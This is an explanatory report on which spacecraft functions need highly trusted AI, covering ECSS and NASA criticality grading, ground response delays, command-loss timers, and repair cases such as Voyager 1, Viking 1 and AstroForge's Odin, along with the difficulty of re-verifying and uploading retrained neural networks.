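# Critical Spacecraft Functions That Need Highly Trusted AI, and Why It Is Harder to Verify Than on the Ground

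## Spacecraft functions, the severity of failure and the meaning of trust

A spacecraft has to keep itself powered, warm, correctly pointed and in touch with Earth while it does its job. Software runs most of this work, and engineers have long used spacecraft autonomy, which lets parts of the work run without a command from the ground for each step. A newer addition is artificial intelligence (AI), which here means programs, usually neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a program can do little harm in some onboard jobs, but in others a wrong output can end the mission or kill a crew within hours or seconds.

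Software failures are also harder to deal with in space than on the ground. *Space AI*, a survey of the field (Wang, 2025), contrasts the conditions in which most AI has been developed (plentiful data, easy maintenance and upgrades, fast links and people watching) with those of a space mission, where hardware faces radiation, vacuum and temperature swings, energy is scarce, and communication is slow. *Beyond the Black Box* (Manovi, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for trust to the same conditions. Strict reliability demands, limited resources and few chances to intervene make it more important that people can see why the software did what it did.

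### Bus, payload and the onboard response to faults

Engineers divide a spacecraft into a bus and a payload. The bus provides power, heat control, propulsion, control of orientation (called attitude), communications and computing. The payload is the equipment the bus carries, such as a camera or a radar. If the camera fails, the rest of the spacecraft still works, but a power failure disables the camera too. A fault in one part of the bus can also spread to others. For example, a satellite that loses control of its attitude may turn its solar panels away from the Sun and its antenna away from Earth, and so lose power and communications.

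The division is only a rough guide to how serious a failure would be. If a satellite carries only one instrument, losing it ends the mission. NASA therefore puts software for the primary instruments of an uncrewed mission in the same class as software for propulsion and power.

A spacecraft enters safe mode when it has a problem that its software cannot fix. It suspends normal work, turns its solar panels to the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits, contacts the ground and waits while controllers work out what happened and return it to service. This works for an orbiter coasting around a planet, which can often wait for days, but not for a lander descending under a parachute. Safe mode also needs enough working equipment to find the Sun and point at it, so a fault in the functions that safe mode uses is worse than a fault elsewhere.

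Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the set of onboard functions that notice a fault, locate it and restore a safe state. A reaction wheel, for example, is a motor-driven flywheel that turns the spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. A monitor detects a fault when the wheel's speed no longer matches the command. The system then isolates the fault to the wheel, its speed sensor or its electronics, since each has a different remedy. Recovery may be a restart, a switch to a spare wheel or, if those fail, safe mode. European projects follow standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. ECSS's *Dependability* (2017) requires designers to compare the time needed for detection and reconfiguration with the time the fault takes to spread, under worst-case conditions. ECSS's companion safety standard (2017)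 requires that flight crew and mission control be able to override automatic safing and switches to spares.

### What people mean by AI on a spacecraft

Much of what people call AI in space is fixed automation, which follows rules written in advance. For example, the software may switch off a heater if the battery voltage drops below a threshold. A controller that uses a formula to compute a turning force from a pointing error is also fixed automation, however complex the formula. Fixed automation can still surprise its makers because rules interact, but an engineer can read each rule and trace a bad output back to it.

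In onboard planning, engineers supply goals, constraints and a model of what each action does, and the software searches for a sequence of actions that meets the goals within the constraints. Because the software generates the plans, testers have to gain confidence in plans they have never seen, but they can inspect the model that the software uses.

A learned component has no such model to read. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning produces such a component. A program tries actions in thousands to millions of simulated runs, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts a neural network towards the actions that score well. The resulting networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, and can run on a modest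 flight computer.

Once trained, such a network is typically static and deterministic. It does not normally keep learning in flight, and it gives the same action whenever it receives the same observation. Its behavior is still hard to predict in situations unlike those in training, because no one specified the link between observation and action and engineers have no written rule to work from. Hobbs and colleagues add that traditional verification mostly checks that code runs correctly on the flight hardware, often with pre-recorded data. Such a test cannot show where a series of the network's own decisions will take the spacecraft.

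The label "AI" can cover automation both with and without learned components. Wang's examples of "AI-enabled autonomy" include Mars rovers that assess hazards from camera images, the automated collision-avoidance process of the Starlink satellite constellation, and the landing of Falcon 9 rocket boosters using real-time sensing and closed-loop control. None of these descriptions implies a learned component, and Wang's evidence for learned landing guidance comes from simulated descents. A good flight record for automation is therefore weak evidence that neural networks are reliable in flight.

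It also matters which part of the control the network handles. Spacecraft control has several layers. An operator's intent becomes a set of tasks, the tasks become a path, the path becomes position or attitude commands, and a low-level controller turns those commands into thrust or wheel speeds. A network may handle one layer while conventional software handles the rest. "AI controls the satellite" can mean that a network chooses where to point and a conventional controller turns the satellite, or that the network commands the wheels directly.

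### How agencies grade software by consequence

Both ECSS and NASA grade software before deciding how much assurance work it needs, and neither grading begins with whether the software is AI.

ECSS starts from the function that the software performs and the worst result if that function fails. A function fails if it stops, or if it runs wrongly, late, out of sequence or when it isn't wanted. ECSS uses the same four severity levels for safety and dependability. Catastrophic consequences include loss of life, permanently disabling injury and the loss of a crewed vehicle to which the spacecraft is attached. Critical consequences include the loss of the mission and major damage to another spacecraft. The third level is major degradation of the mission, and the fourth is minor effects. The boundaries between levels are not perfectly sharp. For example, "loss of system" is catastrophic while "loss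 of mission" is critical, and the customer and supplier have to agree on how to interpret the criteria for their project.

The severity level determines the function's criticality. The software that performs the function then receives a criticality category from A to D, which also depends on whether there is a "compensating provision", meaning a backup in hardware, other software or an operating procedure. The rules below come from ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025), the current software standard. Its definitions don't include specific functions, so the examples are illustrations based on the severity scale.

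| Category | Software that belongs in it | Example function |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sole means of performing a function whose failure can be catastrophic, or part of the backup for one | Aborting an approach to a crewed station when the main guidance goes wrong |
| B | Catastrophic function with an adequate backup; sole means of, or backup for, a critical function | Pointing an uncrewed satellite that has no other way to control its attitude |
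| C | Critical function with an adequate backup; sole means of, or backup for, a major function | Running one of a science mission's several main instruments |
| D | Major function with an adequate backup; any function whose failure has only minor effects | Sorting images before transmission |

The backup rule can allow a spacecraft to use a learned component without anyone having to show that the component is flawless. Suppose that a neural network guides a vehicle towards a crewed station. On its own, the network would be category A software. If a separate system can abort the approach, the network may drop to category B, but any software in the abort system then becomes category A. The burden of proof moves from the network to a simpler system, which may be much easier to verify.

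ECSS allows this reduction only if the project demonstrates that the backup works in all conditions, leaving aside failures of the backup itself, and if the backup has enough time to act in every situation. For example, an operating procedure that takes two hours does not qualify if the fault causes its damage in two minutes.

ECSS also bars projects from using the probability of software failure to set the category, and holds that analysts can assess software functions only qualitatively. Developers of neural networks usually report success rates, but under this rule a network that errs once in ten thousand cases starts in the same category as one that errs once in ten. The rule may look harsh, but a success rate holds only for conditions like those of the test, and testers know least about the conditions of flight.

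NASA classifies software by mission type as well as by function. Class A covers software for human-rated space systems, including life support, rendezvous and docking, electrical power and fault recovery. Class B covers software for uncrewed spacecraft, including propulsion, power, navigation, thermal control, fault protection and primary instruments. Class C covers secondary instruments and mission support, Class D basic science and engineering tools, Class E design concepts and research, and Class F business and general computing. NASA defines these classes in NPR 7150.2D, a directive it lists as effective from March 2022 until March 2027.

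NASA separately assesses whether software is safety-critical. Software can qualify by causing or contributing to a hazard, controlling one, limiting the damage, or detecting and correcting a dangerous state. Monitors and backups therefore count too, much as they do in Europe.

NASA's software classes also reflect how much the agency has invested in a system and how far people depend on it, so software with the same function can fall into different classes. Attitude control software on a large uncrewed observatory belongs to Class B. The mission software of CubeSats, small satellites built from standard ten-centimetre units, belongs to Class C, and this includes attitude control, because the agency has less to lose. Small satellites are therefore a natural place to try out learned components, but a success there meets a lower standard than a flagship mission would set.

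### Trust and the trust gap

While a criticality category describes what is at stake, trust concerns the person who has to rely on the software. Hobbs and colleagues use J. D. Lee and K. A. See's 2004 definition of trust in automation as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Both conditions matter because an operator hardly needs trust if they can check every output before it takes effect, or if they lose nothing when the output is wrong.

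Trust is an attitude, so it can be mistaken. Hobbs and colleagues want it calibrated, meaning matched to the system's performance and to the situation in which people will use it. A team that trusts software too much gives it more onboard authority (permission to act without prior approval) than its performance justifies. Operators who trust a system too little switch it off when it would have helped, or make it wait for an approval that arrives too late. By this standard, a single level of trust for a whole spacecraft makes little sense, because a network may deserve trust only in the conditions it was trained for.

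People need evidence to calibrate their trust, and Hobbs and colleagues see the lack of it as the main barrier to adoption. They call this problem the "trust gap", a term from a 2023 paper by Hobbs and others. Autonomous systems have had too little testing for people to trust them, and this lack of trust prevents extensive testing. On the ground, a developer can often break the circle through trial and error, but a satellite operator who hands over control for an experiment may lose the satellite.

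One way around this problem is to start with functions where mistakes are tolerable. Early experiments with learned control of spacecraft have concentrated on attitude, and Hobbs and colleagues suspect this is because attitude control is easier to train and safer to test than control of the spacecraft's path. The strategy is sensible, but it means that flight experience accumulates in the functions that need trust least, and how far that experience carries over to the others is debatable.

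### Four questions for ranking functions

This report uses the same four questions to compare functions as different as docking and image sorting. The questions are its own, not any agency's, though they draw a good deal on the ECSS rules on severity and backups.

1. How bad is the worst failure?
2. How quickly does it become irreversible?
3. Can the ground or crew step in before then?
4. Does an independent backup exist?

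Severity comes first because a function whose worst failure is trivial needs little trust, whatever the other answers are. The questions about speed and intervention belong together because the time to harm must be compared with the time needed to intervene. That is either the ground response time, which is the interval between an event on board and the arrival of a corrective command from Earth, or the time a crew needs to notice and act. The word "independent" in the last question matters because ECSS has analysts treat several failures with a common cause as a single failure. Two copies of one neural network would misjudge the same scene in the same way, so the second would not be a backup against that error.

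Phi-sat-1, an ESA experiment launched in 2020, is a well-known use of onboard autonomy with a low score. A neural network on a small Earth-observation satellite picked out images that were too cloudy to be worth sending down. At worst, the network deletes good pictures. That loss is immediate and permanent, since no command from Earth can recover deleted data, but its speed and irreversibility matter little because the harm is so small. The satellite is in no danger, it can photograph most places again on a later pass, and controllers who distrust the filter can turn it off and transmit everything.

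AEGIS, which NASA has used on its Mars rovers, selects rocks for closer study. On the Curiosity rover, it aims an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and determines the rock's composition from the flash. It can do this after a drive, before scientists on Earth have seen the new surroundings. AEGIS on Curiosity finds rocks by conventional image analysis and ranks them by criteria that the scientists set beforehand, although press reports often call it AI. A bad choice wastes a few laser shots, some energy and some time. The science team can pick a better target in the next round of commands, and can still choose targets by hand as a backup. The laser could conceivably do serious damage if it struck the rover, but a fixed limit on where the instrument may point can prevent that regardless of which rock AEGIS chooses.

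Phi-sat-1 and AEGIS rank about equally low, although only Phi-sat-1 used a neural network, because the ranking depends on the job rather than the technique. An image classifier similar to the one on Phi-sat-1 could look for boulders beneath a lander. Missing one could destroy the spacecraft within seconds, before anyone on Earth knew of it, so only a backup already on board could help.

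## How long a spacecraft must act before the ground can respond

Many faults develop more slowly than a collision with a boulder, so help from Earth may arrive in time. That depends on the ground response time, the sum of separate delays that engineers can estimate before launch.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a battery starts to overheat on a satellite that is out of contact with Earth. Controllers cannot find out until the next contact window, when the satellite and a ground station can exchange signals. The satellite then transmits its telemetry, the measurements of its own condition, which travels to Earth at the speed of light. Controllers diagnose the fault, choose a remedy and check the commands. If the contact window has closed by then, they have to wait for another before transmitting the commands. The commands take as long to reach the satellite as the telemetry took to reach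 Earth.

Written as a sum, the ground response time R is:

R = W₁ + D + L + H + W₂ + U + L

- W₁ is the wait for the first contact window.
- D is the time needed to transmit the telemetry.
- L is the signal's travel time in one direction.
- H is the time people spend on diagnosis and decision.
- W₂ is the wait for a window in which to reply, or zero if the first is still open.
- U is the time needed to transmit the commands.

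The spacecraft also needs some time, E, to carry out the commands. If the time to harm is shorter than R + E, help from the ground comes too late. Something on board must then have the authority to act, and on an uncrewed spacecraft that is software.

This rule calls for onboard authority but not for AI. If the right response to a hot battery is always to disconnect it, fixed automation is enough. The case for a learned component is stronger when the right response depends on circumstances that engineers cannot list beforehand. Engineers can also give the ground more time to respond before harm occurs by using a larger battery or designing a good safe mode.

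### From low Earth orbit to Jupiter

Signal travel time is the only part of the total delay that more money or staff cannot reduce. Stanford University's *Designing spacecraft that operate like self-driving cars* (2024) gives about 1.28 seconds for a message to reach the Moon. The travel time to Mars changes as the planets move. It is about 12.5 minutes when Mars is 1.5 astronomical units from Earth (one unit is the average distance from Earth to the Sun), and *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) gives a maximum of 22 minutes.

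According to the same paper, controllers usually send commands to Mars rovers every one to three days. The paper also describes a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which would be 45 minutes from Earth by radio and would alternate between 42 hours in contact and 42 hours out of contact.

A satellite in a near-polar orbit 500 kilometres up, for example, circles Earth about every 95 minutes. A single ground station at middle latitudes gets roughly four usable passes a day, each lasting about ten minutes. The passes come in two pairs about twelve hours apart, leaving gaps of around ten hours. A satellite in low lunar orbit spends about 45 minutes of each two-hour orbit behind the Moon as seen from Earth.

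The totals below assume one hour for diagnosis and decision, ten minutes for all transmission, and a fault at the worst possible moment.

| Spacecraft and contact arrangement | Longest wait for contact | Signal travel, both ways | Ground response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, one station | About 11 hours, including the wait to reply | Under 0.02 seconds | About 12 hours |
| Near side of the Moon, stations around the world | None | 2.6 seconds | 1 hour 10 minutes |
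| Low lunar orbit, stations around the world | 45 minutes | 2.6 seconds | About 2 hours |
| Mars at 1.5 astronomical units, antennas already tracking | None | 25 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Mars rover on a routine schedule | 1 to 3 days between commands | 25 minutes | 1 to 3 days |
| Europa lander, in contact | None | 90 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Europa lander, at the start of a blackout | 42 hours | 90 minutes | About 45 hours |

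The low-orbit satellite can wait longer for help than a spacecraft at Mars. Signal travel accounts for less than a millionth of its total delay, and almost all the rest is waiting for contact with the ground. Long waits are common because most of the day falls within the two long gaps between contacts. After a fault at a random time, the satellite waits between four and five hours on average for the first contact.

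A short delay in the control room can also add many hours to the total. If diagnosis takes one hour, the team can reply on the second pass of the pair. If it takes two, they miss that pass, and the total rises from about 12 hours to about 22.

At Mars, the largest source of delay depends on how the spacecraft is being operated. A rover on a routine schedule waits far longer between commands than a signal takes to travel. If antennas are already tracking the spacecraft and controllers have a response ready that takes ten minutes to confirm, the total delay falls to 45 minutes, more than half of which is signal travel. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, so it is over before Earth receives the signal that it has begun.

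### What more antennas can buy

The low-orbit figure assumes a single station, but an operator can pay for more. LizzieSat-1, a small commercial satellite, sends data down through leased stations at least 16 times a day, or about once per orbit. If every contact also carried commands, the worst case in the table would fall from 12 hours to about three. Relay satellites, which pass on signals from spacecraft out of range of any ground station, shorten the wait further. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes communication in low orbit as nearly real-time, with a delay of one or two seconds.

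This weakens the case for onboard AI in low orbit, at least where faults take hours to cause damage. An operator there can often choose between trusting the software and buying more contact time with the ground. Relay satellites may give operators the same choice at the Moon. The American company Intuitive Machines plans to launch its first lunar relay satellite with its next lander, IM-3, and four more in 2028, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026).

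Antennas that can reach spacecraft farther out are scarce. Gialich (2025) writes in *Ground Communications* that the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of long-range stations, is already oversubscribed with the agency's own missions. Gialich's company, AstroForge, which hopes to mine asteroids, had to rent dishes from several owners instead. NASA cites congested networks as one reason for developing *AstroNav*, an instrument that lets a spacecraft work out its own position. It is due to fly to lunar orbit in late 2027.

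No network can shorten the time a signal takes to travel between a spacecraft and Earth. Voyager 1 was due to reach a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *Legacies and impacts* (2026). At that distance, even an instant reply from Earth arrives two days after the event that prompted it.

### When the ground sees less than it needs

Contact is of limited use if little information gets through. Data rates fall with distance. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's rate drops from 4 million bits per second at its closest point to Earth to 500 bits per second at its farthest. A one-megabyte image would take two seconds at the higher rate and almost four and a half hours at the lower one. Voyager sends its health reports at 40 bits per second. Engineers must therefore decide in advance which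 measurements a spacecraft will send, and the one that would explain an unexpected fault may not be among them.

Planets, moons and the Sun can also interrupt contact with Earth. In an occultation, a planet or moon blocks the line between the spacecraft and Earth, usually for minutes or hours. In a solar conjunction, Mars passes nearly behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the Sun disrupts the radio signal, which can black out Mars missions for up to 21 days. Controllers know these dates years ahead and can put a spacecraft into a quiet state beforehand, but a fault that begins on the first day of a blackout may develop for up to three weeks before they can respond.

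Loss of pointing is harder to plan for. A high-gain antenna concentrates its signal in a narrow beam, so if the spacecraft turns away from Earth, the link fails and the ground cannot use it to send the commands that would turn the spacecraft back. Most spacecraft also carry a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam needs little aiming but carries far less data. On the Perseverance rover, the high-gain antenna can receive commands from Earth at 160 to 600 bits per second, while the low-gain antenna receives them at 10. A ten-kilobyte command file would take between two and nine minutes to arrive through the high-gain antenna and more than two hours through the low-gain one. A fault that requires help from the ground can therefore also slow the ground's response.

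Software meant to protect a spacecraft can also cut off its contact with the ground. Starfish Space, a Seattle company, lost its Otter 24C satellite about a month after launching it in October 2026 to inspect dead satellites for NASA. According to РБК-Україна's *NASA втратила унікальний супутник*, a Ukrainian news report, investigators traced the loss to an error in the fault protection of the satellite's bus. The error switched the radio transmitter off completely, and the company could not restore contact. The satellite was in low Earth orbit, but with its transmitter off, more ground stations would not have helped.

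### The command-loss timer

Spacecraft use a command-loss timer to detect when they can no longer receive commands from Earth. The timer is a countdown that restarts whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software responds as if the receiver has failed, and may switch to backup radio equipment, enter safe mode or do both.

A spacecraft may hear nothing from the ground because it can no longer receive commands, or because controllers had nothing to send or could not get time on an antenna. The timer must therefore run longer than the longest planned silence, but expire before a spacecraft that cannot receive commands comes to harm. A one-week timer would run out during a 21-day blackout at Mars, so controllers would have to lengthen it beforehand.

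The timer gives the spacecraft limited authority to act on its own. It does not diagnose faults or learn, and testers can check it on the ground by withholding commands and observing the response. It also handles a failure that the ground cannot fix, however quickly it responds, because a spacecraft with a dead receiver cannot receive the command to switch to the spare.

### How AstroForge lost Odin

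AstroForge's Odin mission shows how much the actual response time can differ from the planned one. The company launched the 120-kilogram spacecraft in February 2025 to fly past an asteroid that might contain valuable metals. In *Odin't*, the company's debrief, Snowden reports that AstroForge built it in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30% chance of success.

If its solar panels failed, Odin could run on its battery for about two and a half hours before it came to harm. For the first four hours, AstroForge relied on one ground station, a five-metre dish in Australia. Incorrect settings there prevented any communication for at least the first 45 minutes.

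German radio amateurs, listening with their own large dish, picked up the first signal about seven hours into the flight. Gialich recounts in *Earning the Learnings* that it lasted 13 seconds and that his team spent hours confirming that it came from Odin. Diagnosis therefore added several hours to a seven-hour wait, while the time to harm was two and a half hours. If the solar panels had produced no power, Odin would have failed before anyone knew of the problem. The late signal implied that they were producing some.

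A second signal, about ten hours later, gave the team little information about the spacecraft's condition. The transmitter's amplifier switched off, but a healthy spacecraft would have done this routinely, and one short of power would have done it when it went back to sleep. Odin was also moving away from Earth fast. By then the team was using beams about 0.3 degrees wide, so a small error in the predicted position could make them miss the spacecraft. They searched in a spiral up to one degree from the expected path.

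Other stations failed for ordinary reasons. An amplifier in the Azores burned out the day before launch, and interference from a new mobile-phone tower overwhelmed a dish in India. A test signal that nobody could turn off made another Indian dish useless for eight hours. According to *'I think we all know that hope is fading.'* (2025), the last contact came 20 hours after liftoff.

AstroForge never established the cause. Its leading theory is that the solar panels did not fully extend, and its main alternative is that Odin was tumbling and its antenna pointed at Earth only briefly. Gialich accepts that the ground failures may have ended the mission, but if a panel was jammed, better stations might only have let the team watch the battery drain. More capable software on board might not have freed the panel either. Odin is therefore better evidence of how long a spacecraft may wait for contact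 than of the value of autonomy. The company nominally had a station ready from the start, but no one received a signal for the first seven hours.

### The plan to fly Autonomy-1 without commands

Some of the AstroForge remedies Snowden lists are conventional, such as a beacon that starts automatically when the spacecraft boots up and coverage by at least two ground stations at that point. The company's other project, Autonomy-1, goes much further. Gialich announced it on 22 September 2026 as a spacecraft meant to complete its mission in Earth orbit without receiving anything from the ground. He wrote, "We do not intend to send the spacecraft a single command" after it separates from the rocket (quoted in Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

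Autonomy-1 will still transmit telemetry and scientific data, so engineers can follow what it does. Software called Solo will coordinate the spacecraft's functions, including the work of a NASA instrument for studying the Sun's influence on space. Solo runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic and uses physical models. The company calls Solo a "spacecraft intelligence model", but that term doesn't specify how much of Solo is learned.

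AstroForge planned to try Solo first in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, its next asteroid mission. Solo would process live flight data and make decisions without controlling the spacecraft. DeepSpace-2 may now launch after Autonomy-1, which is due in early 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. AstroForge (2026) advertised DeepSpace-2 for late 2026, but the spacecraft is to share a rocket with IM-3, which Intuitive Machines now expects to launch in March or April 2027. Unless AstroForge finds another launch for DeepSpace-2 or Nova is also delayed, Solo could control a spacecraft before finishing, or even starting, its shadow-mode trial.

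AstroForge describes Autonomy-1 as the first mission to operate without any commands after separation. LEV-2, a tiny Japanese rover, is a smaller precedent. In 2024 it drove on the Moon, took pictures and transmitted them without remote control. Autonomy-1 has a longer and more varied job, but its orbit makes the test easier in one respect. AstroForge says it does "not intend" to send commands, but the ground could still help if the company changed its mind.

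An ordinary command-loss timer would be useless on such a flight because it would expire even if the radio were working. AstroForge will need another way for the spacecraft to detect a broken receiver, or accept that it cannot. If the company loses contact with Autonomy-1, as it did with Odin, it will also have to decide whether to keep to the plan or try to save the spacecraft.

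## What can be repaired or changed after launch

Repairing a spacecraft after launch can mean physically working on the hardware, switching to a spare already on board, or changing the software. Very few spacecraft are ever visited for repairs, so operators usually have to make them by radio. Spares also run out, so long missions come to depend on software changes.

### Physical repair

The Hubble Space Telescope is the best-known exception. After its launch in 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror had the wrong shape and blurred every image. Space Shuttle astronauts fitted corrective optics and a new camera in 1993, and four more crews visited by 2009. The telescope needed some of these repairs to keep working. It has six gyroscopes, which measure how it turns, and when a fourth one failed in November 1999, the telescope went into safe mode. A crew replaced all six the next month.

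Hubble's designers planned for astronauts to service the telescope. They chose an orbit the Shuttle could reach and added handrails, a fixture for the Shuttle's robotic arm, and equipment boxes that an astronaut in thick gloves could swap. The Shuttle last flew in 2011, so when gyroscopes failed again, NASA could not send a crew to replace them. In 2024 it began pointing the telescope with only one gyroscope.

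Commercial life-extension vehicles offer a more limited service. Northrop Grumman's MEV-1 docked in 2020 with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running low on fuel, and MEV-2 docked with another Intelsat satellite in 2021. Each vehicle grips the satellite's engine nozzle and steers both spacecraft with its own thrusters. Neither vehicle can open the satellite or replace parts inside it, such as a failed computer.

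Most spacecraft are not designed to be serviced after launch. Handholds, connectors and removable boxes add mass and cost, and technicians usually seal the fuel valves before launch. Servicing suits large satellites in geostationary orbit because they are expensive and orbit in nearly the same plane, so one vehicle can reach several. Satellites in low orbit travel in many different planes, and changing plane takes so much fuel that replacing a small satellite is usually cheaper. No servicing vehicle can reach a probe near Jupiter. In 2024 NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a robot meant to refuel an old satellite, partly because the industry had lost interest in refuelling satellites that were not designed to be refuelled.

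### Spare hardware

Designers therefore build spares into the spacecraft before launch. A spacecraft may carry two computers, two receivers and an extra reaction wheel, and either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection can switch between them. Switching is fast, and engineers can rehearse it on Earth, but each spare can replace a failed part only once.

A spare may also be worse than the original. In October 2024 Voyager 1 switched from its main radio transmitter to a much weaker one. NASA thought the spacecraft's fault protection had turned the main one off. The team could not download scientific data or the spacecraft's engineering status until it reactivated the main transmitter the following month.

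### How engineers repaired Voyager 1

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, carried two flight data computers, which package measurements for transmission. The memory of one failed in 1981, according to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*, leaving the spacecraft without a spare. On 14 November 2023, the other stopped producing readable data.

Voyager 1 still received and obeyed commands, but it sent back only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) traced the problem to the flight data computer and restarted it in December, but this did not fix the problem. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* says that engineers often have to consult decades-old documents, whose writers did not foresee today's faults, to find out what a new command might do. Each attempt also took 45 hours, the time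 needed for a command to reach the spacecraft and a reply to return.

On 1 March 2024 the team sent a "poke", a command that made the computer jump to a different point in its program. The reply contained a copy of the computer's whole memory, about 3% of which was corrupted. The memory held 8,192 words of 16 bits each. One failed chip had stored one bit of each of 256 words, and losing that bit corrupted the whole word. NASA (2024) could not determine whether an energetic particle had hit the chip or it had worn out after 46 years.

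Some of the damaged memory words held program code, and no single free stretch of memory could hold all of it. The engineers split the code into sections, found a separate place for each, adjusted the sections to keep them working together, and corrected references to the old location. They had no simulator or duplicate computer to test the result on. JPL's Jeff Mellstrom told EEJournal, "Verification of the code was by inspection only."

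On 18 April the team sent the section of code that packages engineering data, and on 20 April they learned that it worked. A command on 19 May immediately brought back two of the four working science instruments. The other two needed more work, but all four were returning usable data by 13 June, when JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024) appeared. The engineers still had to resynchronise the clocks of the three onboard computers and service the tape recorder.

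The repair took seven months, and Voyager's distance from Earth accounts for only a small part of that. The team didn't send the poke, the command that returned a copy of the broken computer's memory, until three and a half months in. Voyager survived the wait because that computer only handles data, and another one kept the antenna pointed at Earth.

The rescue also required a working receiver, enough healthy memory, code that people could read, and a powerful transmitter on Earth. Only one dish, in Canberra, can send commands to the Voyagers, and NASA planned to keep it offline for upgrades for most of the time between May 2025 and February 2026. There are also limits that software cannot overcome. JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026) reports that engineers turned off another of the spacecraft's instruments in April 2026 to save power.

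### How a command ended the Viking 1 mission

Viking Lander 1 was in better condition than Voyager when its controllers changed its software. It had worked on Mars for more than six years, although NASA had planned for 90 days, and it already had instructions for pointing its main antenna at Earth until 1994. But its batteries were losing capacity, and a review in August 1982 recommended a new way of charging them. Controllers sent the new instructions on 19 November and never heard from the lander again.

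Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that the battery instructions had gone into the memory that held the antenna's pointing directions. The lander kept turning its antenna on schedule, but it used battery settings as angles and so pointed the antenna away from Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had failed earlier, and the other was permanently connected to this antenna, so the error cut off both commands to the lander and telemetry from it.

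The team first suspected low battery voltage and discovered the overwritten memory a week later. It calculated where the antenna must be pointing and transmitted at 80 kilowatts, hoping to get a command in through the weak edges of the antenna's beam. It also made new mistakes under pressure, and three sets of commands in early December were invalid because they lacked a required sequence of bits. Operators took two minutes to enter each command by hand until new software in February 1983 let them send 30 every 20 minutes. Nothing worked, and the project gave up in March. Mudgway leaves open whether something else had also gone wrong, such as a stuck antenna or a computer shut down by low voltage.

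Engineers had even added a form of command-loss timer to the lander ten months earlier. It would make the lander transmit to Earth after about eight weeks without a command. But these transmissions depended on the same pointing directions as normal contact, so a single error disabled both. In April 1983 JPL said in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* that it would listen for such a transmission on 5 May. The mission ended in May with no signal received.

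The team needed to check what else the new instructions would overwrite, because testing whether they charged a battery properly would not have caught this mistake.

### Why retraining reopens verification

Engineers can usually list the functions that a patch to conventional code will affect and concentrate their tests there, though the list may be incomplete, as it was for Viking. They have no such list when they retrain a neural network.

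In the last step of a simple network, the numbers h(x) that earlier layers computed from an observation x are multiplied by weights w and added up to give the output w · h(x). If retraining changes only these weights, by Δ, the output changes by Δ · h(x). Unless the terms of that sum happen to cancel, the output is different, even for observations that the old network handled correctly.

Suppose a network uses images from a docking camera to estimate distance, and it makes errors when the Sun is low. Engineers retrain it with low-Sun images, and the errors disappear. But retraining also changes the weights used for images taken in shadow, so those estimates may be worse than before. Engineers can reuse the old test cases, but they have to run all of them again on the new network. Flight experience with the old network is also weaker evidence that the new one works.

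*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a retrained model may improve on the images that prompted the retraining without being reliable on later ones. The paper proposes a procedure for updating networks that choose which satellite images to transmit. The ground team retrains the network and digitally signs the new version so that the satellite can confirm where it came from. The new version then runs in shadow mode or with restricted authority while the last verified version stays active. Fixed rules determine whether the new version is accepted, and the old one remains available afterwards.

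### Sending a network over a slow link

The new weights also have to reach the spacecraft. Many small satellites receive commands at 9.6 kilobits per second. At that rate, one megabyte takes about 14 minutes to send, and a satellite may be in view of its ground station for only 12 minutes. The table gives upload times for several sizes of network, assuming four bytes per weight and no time lost to errors or other traffic. The two control networks each have ten inputs and three outputs, and are at the small and large ends of the range Hobbs and colleagues describe.

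| File | Size | Time at 9.6 kilobits per second | 12-minute passes needed | Time at 256 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control network, two layers of 64 nodes | 20 kilobytes | 17 seconds | 1 | Under 1 second |
| One-megabyte file | 1 megabyte | 14 minutes | 2 | 31 seconds |
| Control network, six layers of 512 nodes | 5.3 megabytes | 73 minutes | 7 | Under 3 minutes |
| Image network | 20 megabytes | 4 hours 38 minutes | 24 | About 10 minutes |

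Slow links are therefore a serious obstacle to uploading image networks but a minor one for small controllers. With four passes a day, sending the 20-megabyte file would take every pass for six days. A faster radio solves most of the problem in low orbit. On Mars, Perseverance's high-gain antenna can receive 600 bits per second, but at that rate one megabyte would still take almost four hours to send.

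Operators can shrink the upload by sending only what has changed. This works well for a patch to a few lines of code but poorly for a fully retrained network, in which nearly every weight is different. Operators can also retrain only the last layer, which makes the file much smaller. But the new layer can still alter the output for any observation, so retraining less of the network does not reduce the testing needed.

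If a file needs several passes, the ground divides it into numbered blocks. The spacecraft stores the blocks it receives, and the next pass starts with the missing ones. The spacecraft must not run the file before it is complete, because a mixture of old and new weights is a network that nobody has tested. When the last block arrives, the onboard computer calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compares it with the one the ground sent. A mismatch means that some of the data changed on the way, but the check cannot detect a flaw that was already in the network when the ground sent it.

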